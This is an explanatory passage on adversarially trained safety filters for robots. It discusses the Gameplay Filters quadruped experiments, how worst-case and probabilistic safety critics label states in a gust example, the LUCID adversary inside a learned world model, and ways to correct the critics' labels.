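In *Gameplay Filters* (2024), Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues applied the second kind of filter to four-legged robots with 36 state variables. In training, the adversary could push anywhere on the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot failed if any part of it other than a foot touched the ground.

While the robot walks, the filter repeatedly simulates the next three seconds. The simulated robot takes the proposed action and then switches to the safety controller, and the adversary pushes it throughout. The filter accepts the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. Another version checked only for falls within the simulated period. When that period was short, the robot fell more often than with no filter, because the check missed falls that came slightly later.

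The researchers tested a Ghost Robotics S40 by tugging it with a rope and, separately, by having it walk over foam mounds and a slope:

| Filter | Safe runs with tugs | Tugs withstood | Safe runs on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic only | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

People pulled the rope by hand, so the conditions varied between runs, and ten runs per test is a small sample. Still, the result on uneven ground is encouraging because the training used only flat ground. Training against pushes seems to have helped the robot handle ordinary stumbles too. The critic alone gave no benefit on uneven ground, even though it came from the same kind of training. With the gameplay filter, successful crossings of the uneven ground took about two and a half times as long as without a filter.

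Nguyen and colleagues explain that a simulated run can be more useful than the critic's estimate because it can show that an alarm is justified. If the simulator is accurate and the run ends in a fall, the filter has found a permitted disturbance that defeats the safety controller. The critic's alarms come with no such example. However, a run that ends safely doesn't prove that the controller can withstand every permitted disturbance.

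The learned adversary can still miss weaknesses in the filter. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against the finished gameplay filter, and the robot stayed safe in only 3% of 1,000 simulated games, compared with 84% to 89% under random disturbances. They warn against relying on the filter alone where a failure would be catastrophic.

### The label depends on the adversary

Suppose the gust in the edge example has a probability of 0.05 each turn, independent of earlier turns. The robot can fall within five turns in two ways:

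- Gusts come in each of the first three turns, with a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%.
- Gusts come in four of the five turns, and the calm turn is one of the first three. This has a probability of 3 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95, or about 0.0018%.

The total is about 0.014%, or one run in 7,000. A worst-case critic still labels the state unsafe, because the recursion depends on whether a gust is possible, not on how likely it is. If the game has no time limit, the critic labels every state unsafe, however far the robot is from the edge, because a gust on every turn would eventually push the robot off.

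Suppose a weak adversary has learned to send a gust only every other turn. A robot 2 steps from the edge then moves back and forth between 2 steps and 1, so the critic labels its state safe. But two natural gusts in a row would push it off, and its chance of falling within five turns is about 0.27%. That makes this state about 19 times as dangerous as the one the critic labels unsafe when it learns from the strong adversary.

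If a safety critic's labels come from an adversary that is too strong, a filter that uses the critic intervenes needlessly and may stop the robot from doing its job. If the adversary is too weak, the filter lets the robot continue into danger.

An adversary can also be strong but repetitive. If the robot stands on a platform with edges on both sides and the adversary always pushes it left, the critic gets few examples of falls on the right, and its value estimates there may be too high. This error can persist because the adversary learns to choose disturbances with low estimated values, so it is unlikely to try a push to the right that the critic wrongly rates as harmless. Random exploration and varied starting states help to break this cycle.

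Nguyen and colleagues defend worst-case labels by comparing robots with lifts. Engineers certify a lift for every load up to its limit, not for 95% of them. If a filter is too cautious, they argue, the engineer should exclude the conditions that don't matter. This works well for a single load or push but is harder to apply to sequences. Each gust in the edge example is realistic, so ruling out gusts would hide a real danger. The engineer would need to limit the number of consecutive gusts, which a cap on each gust's strength doesn't do.

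### An adversary inside a learned world model

The cap is even harder to choose when the robot learns from camera images. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) trains a critic inside a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The model represents each situation as a list of numbers with no direct physical meaning, so an engineer can't set the cap in newtons.

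Seo and Bajcsy's adversary, LUCID, changes the model's prediction of what happens next. One limit keeps the altered prediction close to the original, and another keeps the resulting state similar to those in the training data. They set both limits using recorded runs held out from training, so that the limits would allow nearly all real outcomes. The critic, the adversary and the safety controller then play the safety game inside the model.

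The researchers first used a simulated car for which they could calculate the correct labels. In one version, a disturbance could reverse the steering. In the other, it could push the car off course. The table shows the share of unsafe states that the critic missed and the share of safe states that it wrongly labelled unsafe:

| Adversary in training | Steering: missed | Steering: false alarms | Pushes: missed | Pushes: false alarms |
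|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the calibrated budget | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated budget | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Double the calibrated budget | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| No limit on unfamiliar states | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

The budget here is the first limit, which restricts how far the prediction may change. With pushes, halving the budget made the critic miss four times as many unsafe states, while doubling it made the critic reject most of the safe ones. The last row shows that the second limit matters too. Without it, the adversary could exploit errors in the world model to produce failures that could never happen.

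Seo and Bajcsy then simulated a robot arm that had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The mass, friction and bounciness of the sliding block varied, but the robot couldn't observe them. With one task policy, the results over 2,000 runs were:

| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Trained without an adversary | 45% | 54% |
| Trained with LUCID | 73% | 19% |
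| Trained with no limit on unfamiliar states | 0% | 43% |

In the remaining runs, the robot ran out of time. The filter in the last row was so cautious that the robot never finished the task, yet it still allowed more than twice as many failures as LUCID. If the critic predicts failure for nearly every action, it gives the safety controller little help in choosing among them.

On a real arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The researchers changed the spatula's surface to vary the friction. But the adversary can't produce outcomes that the world model hasn't learned to represent, so the critic may still miss kinds of failure absent from the training data.

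### Correcting the labels

How an engineer can correct these errors depends on what the critic estimates. The critics described so far estimate the smallest future margin. Another kind estimates the probability of failure, using the share of runs from each state that end in failure.

**Mixing in ordinary runs** affects the two kinds of critic differently. If half of the training runs in the edge example have a gust every turn and half have natural gusts, a probability critic learns that the robot falls from 3 steps away about 50% of the time, which is true only for that mixture of runs. An extra input that identifies the type of run would let the critic learn a separate estimate for each type.

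A worst-case critic like the one in ISAACS is trained on targets computed as if the adversary acts next, even if the current state came from an ordinary run. Ordinary runs can therefore make the critic more accurate in the states the robot usually visits, but they don't make its targets less pessimistic.

Varying the adversary's budget shows how much disturbance a state can withstand. Two gusts can never push the robot off the edge from 3 steps away, but three can. The probability of at least three gusts in five turns is about 0.12%, so the chance of a fall in that time can't be higher. This bound is about eight times the true risk, but unlike a worst-case label, it limits how likely a fall is. Varying the budget also distinguishes states that would share a single worst-case label.

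Importance weights correct a probability critic for the adversary's influence. Suppose the adversary raises the chance of a gust from 0.05 to 0.5 per turn. The robot then falls in about 22% of five-turn runs, which gives the critic plenty of examples. A fall after three gusts in a row counts as 0.001 of a fall, and a fall after four gusts and a calm turn counts as 0.00019. The weighted average is 0.014%, the robot's true chance of falling without the adversary. The worst-case recursion can't use these weights because it takes a minimum over disturbances instead of an average.

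Any error in the assumed gust probabilities makes the weights wrong, but a worst-case label doesn't depend on those probabilities. If one gust raises the chance of another on the next turn to 0.5, the probability of three in a row at the start rises from 0.0125% to 1.25%. The worst-case critic labels the state unsafe in both cases.
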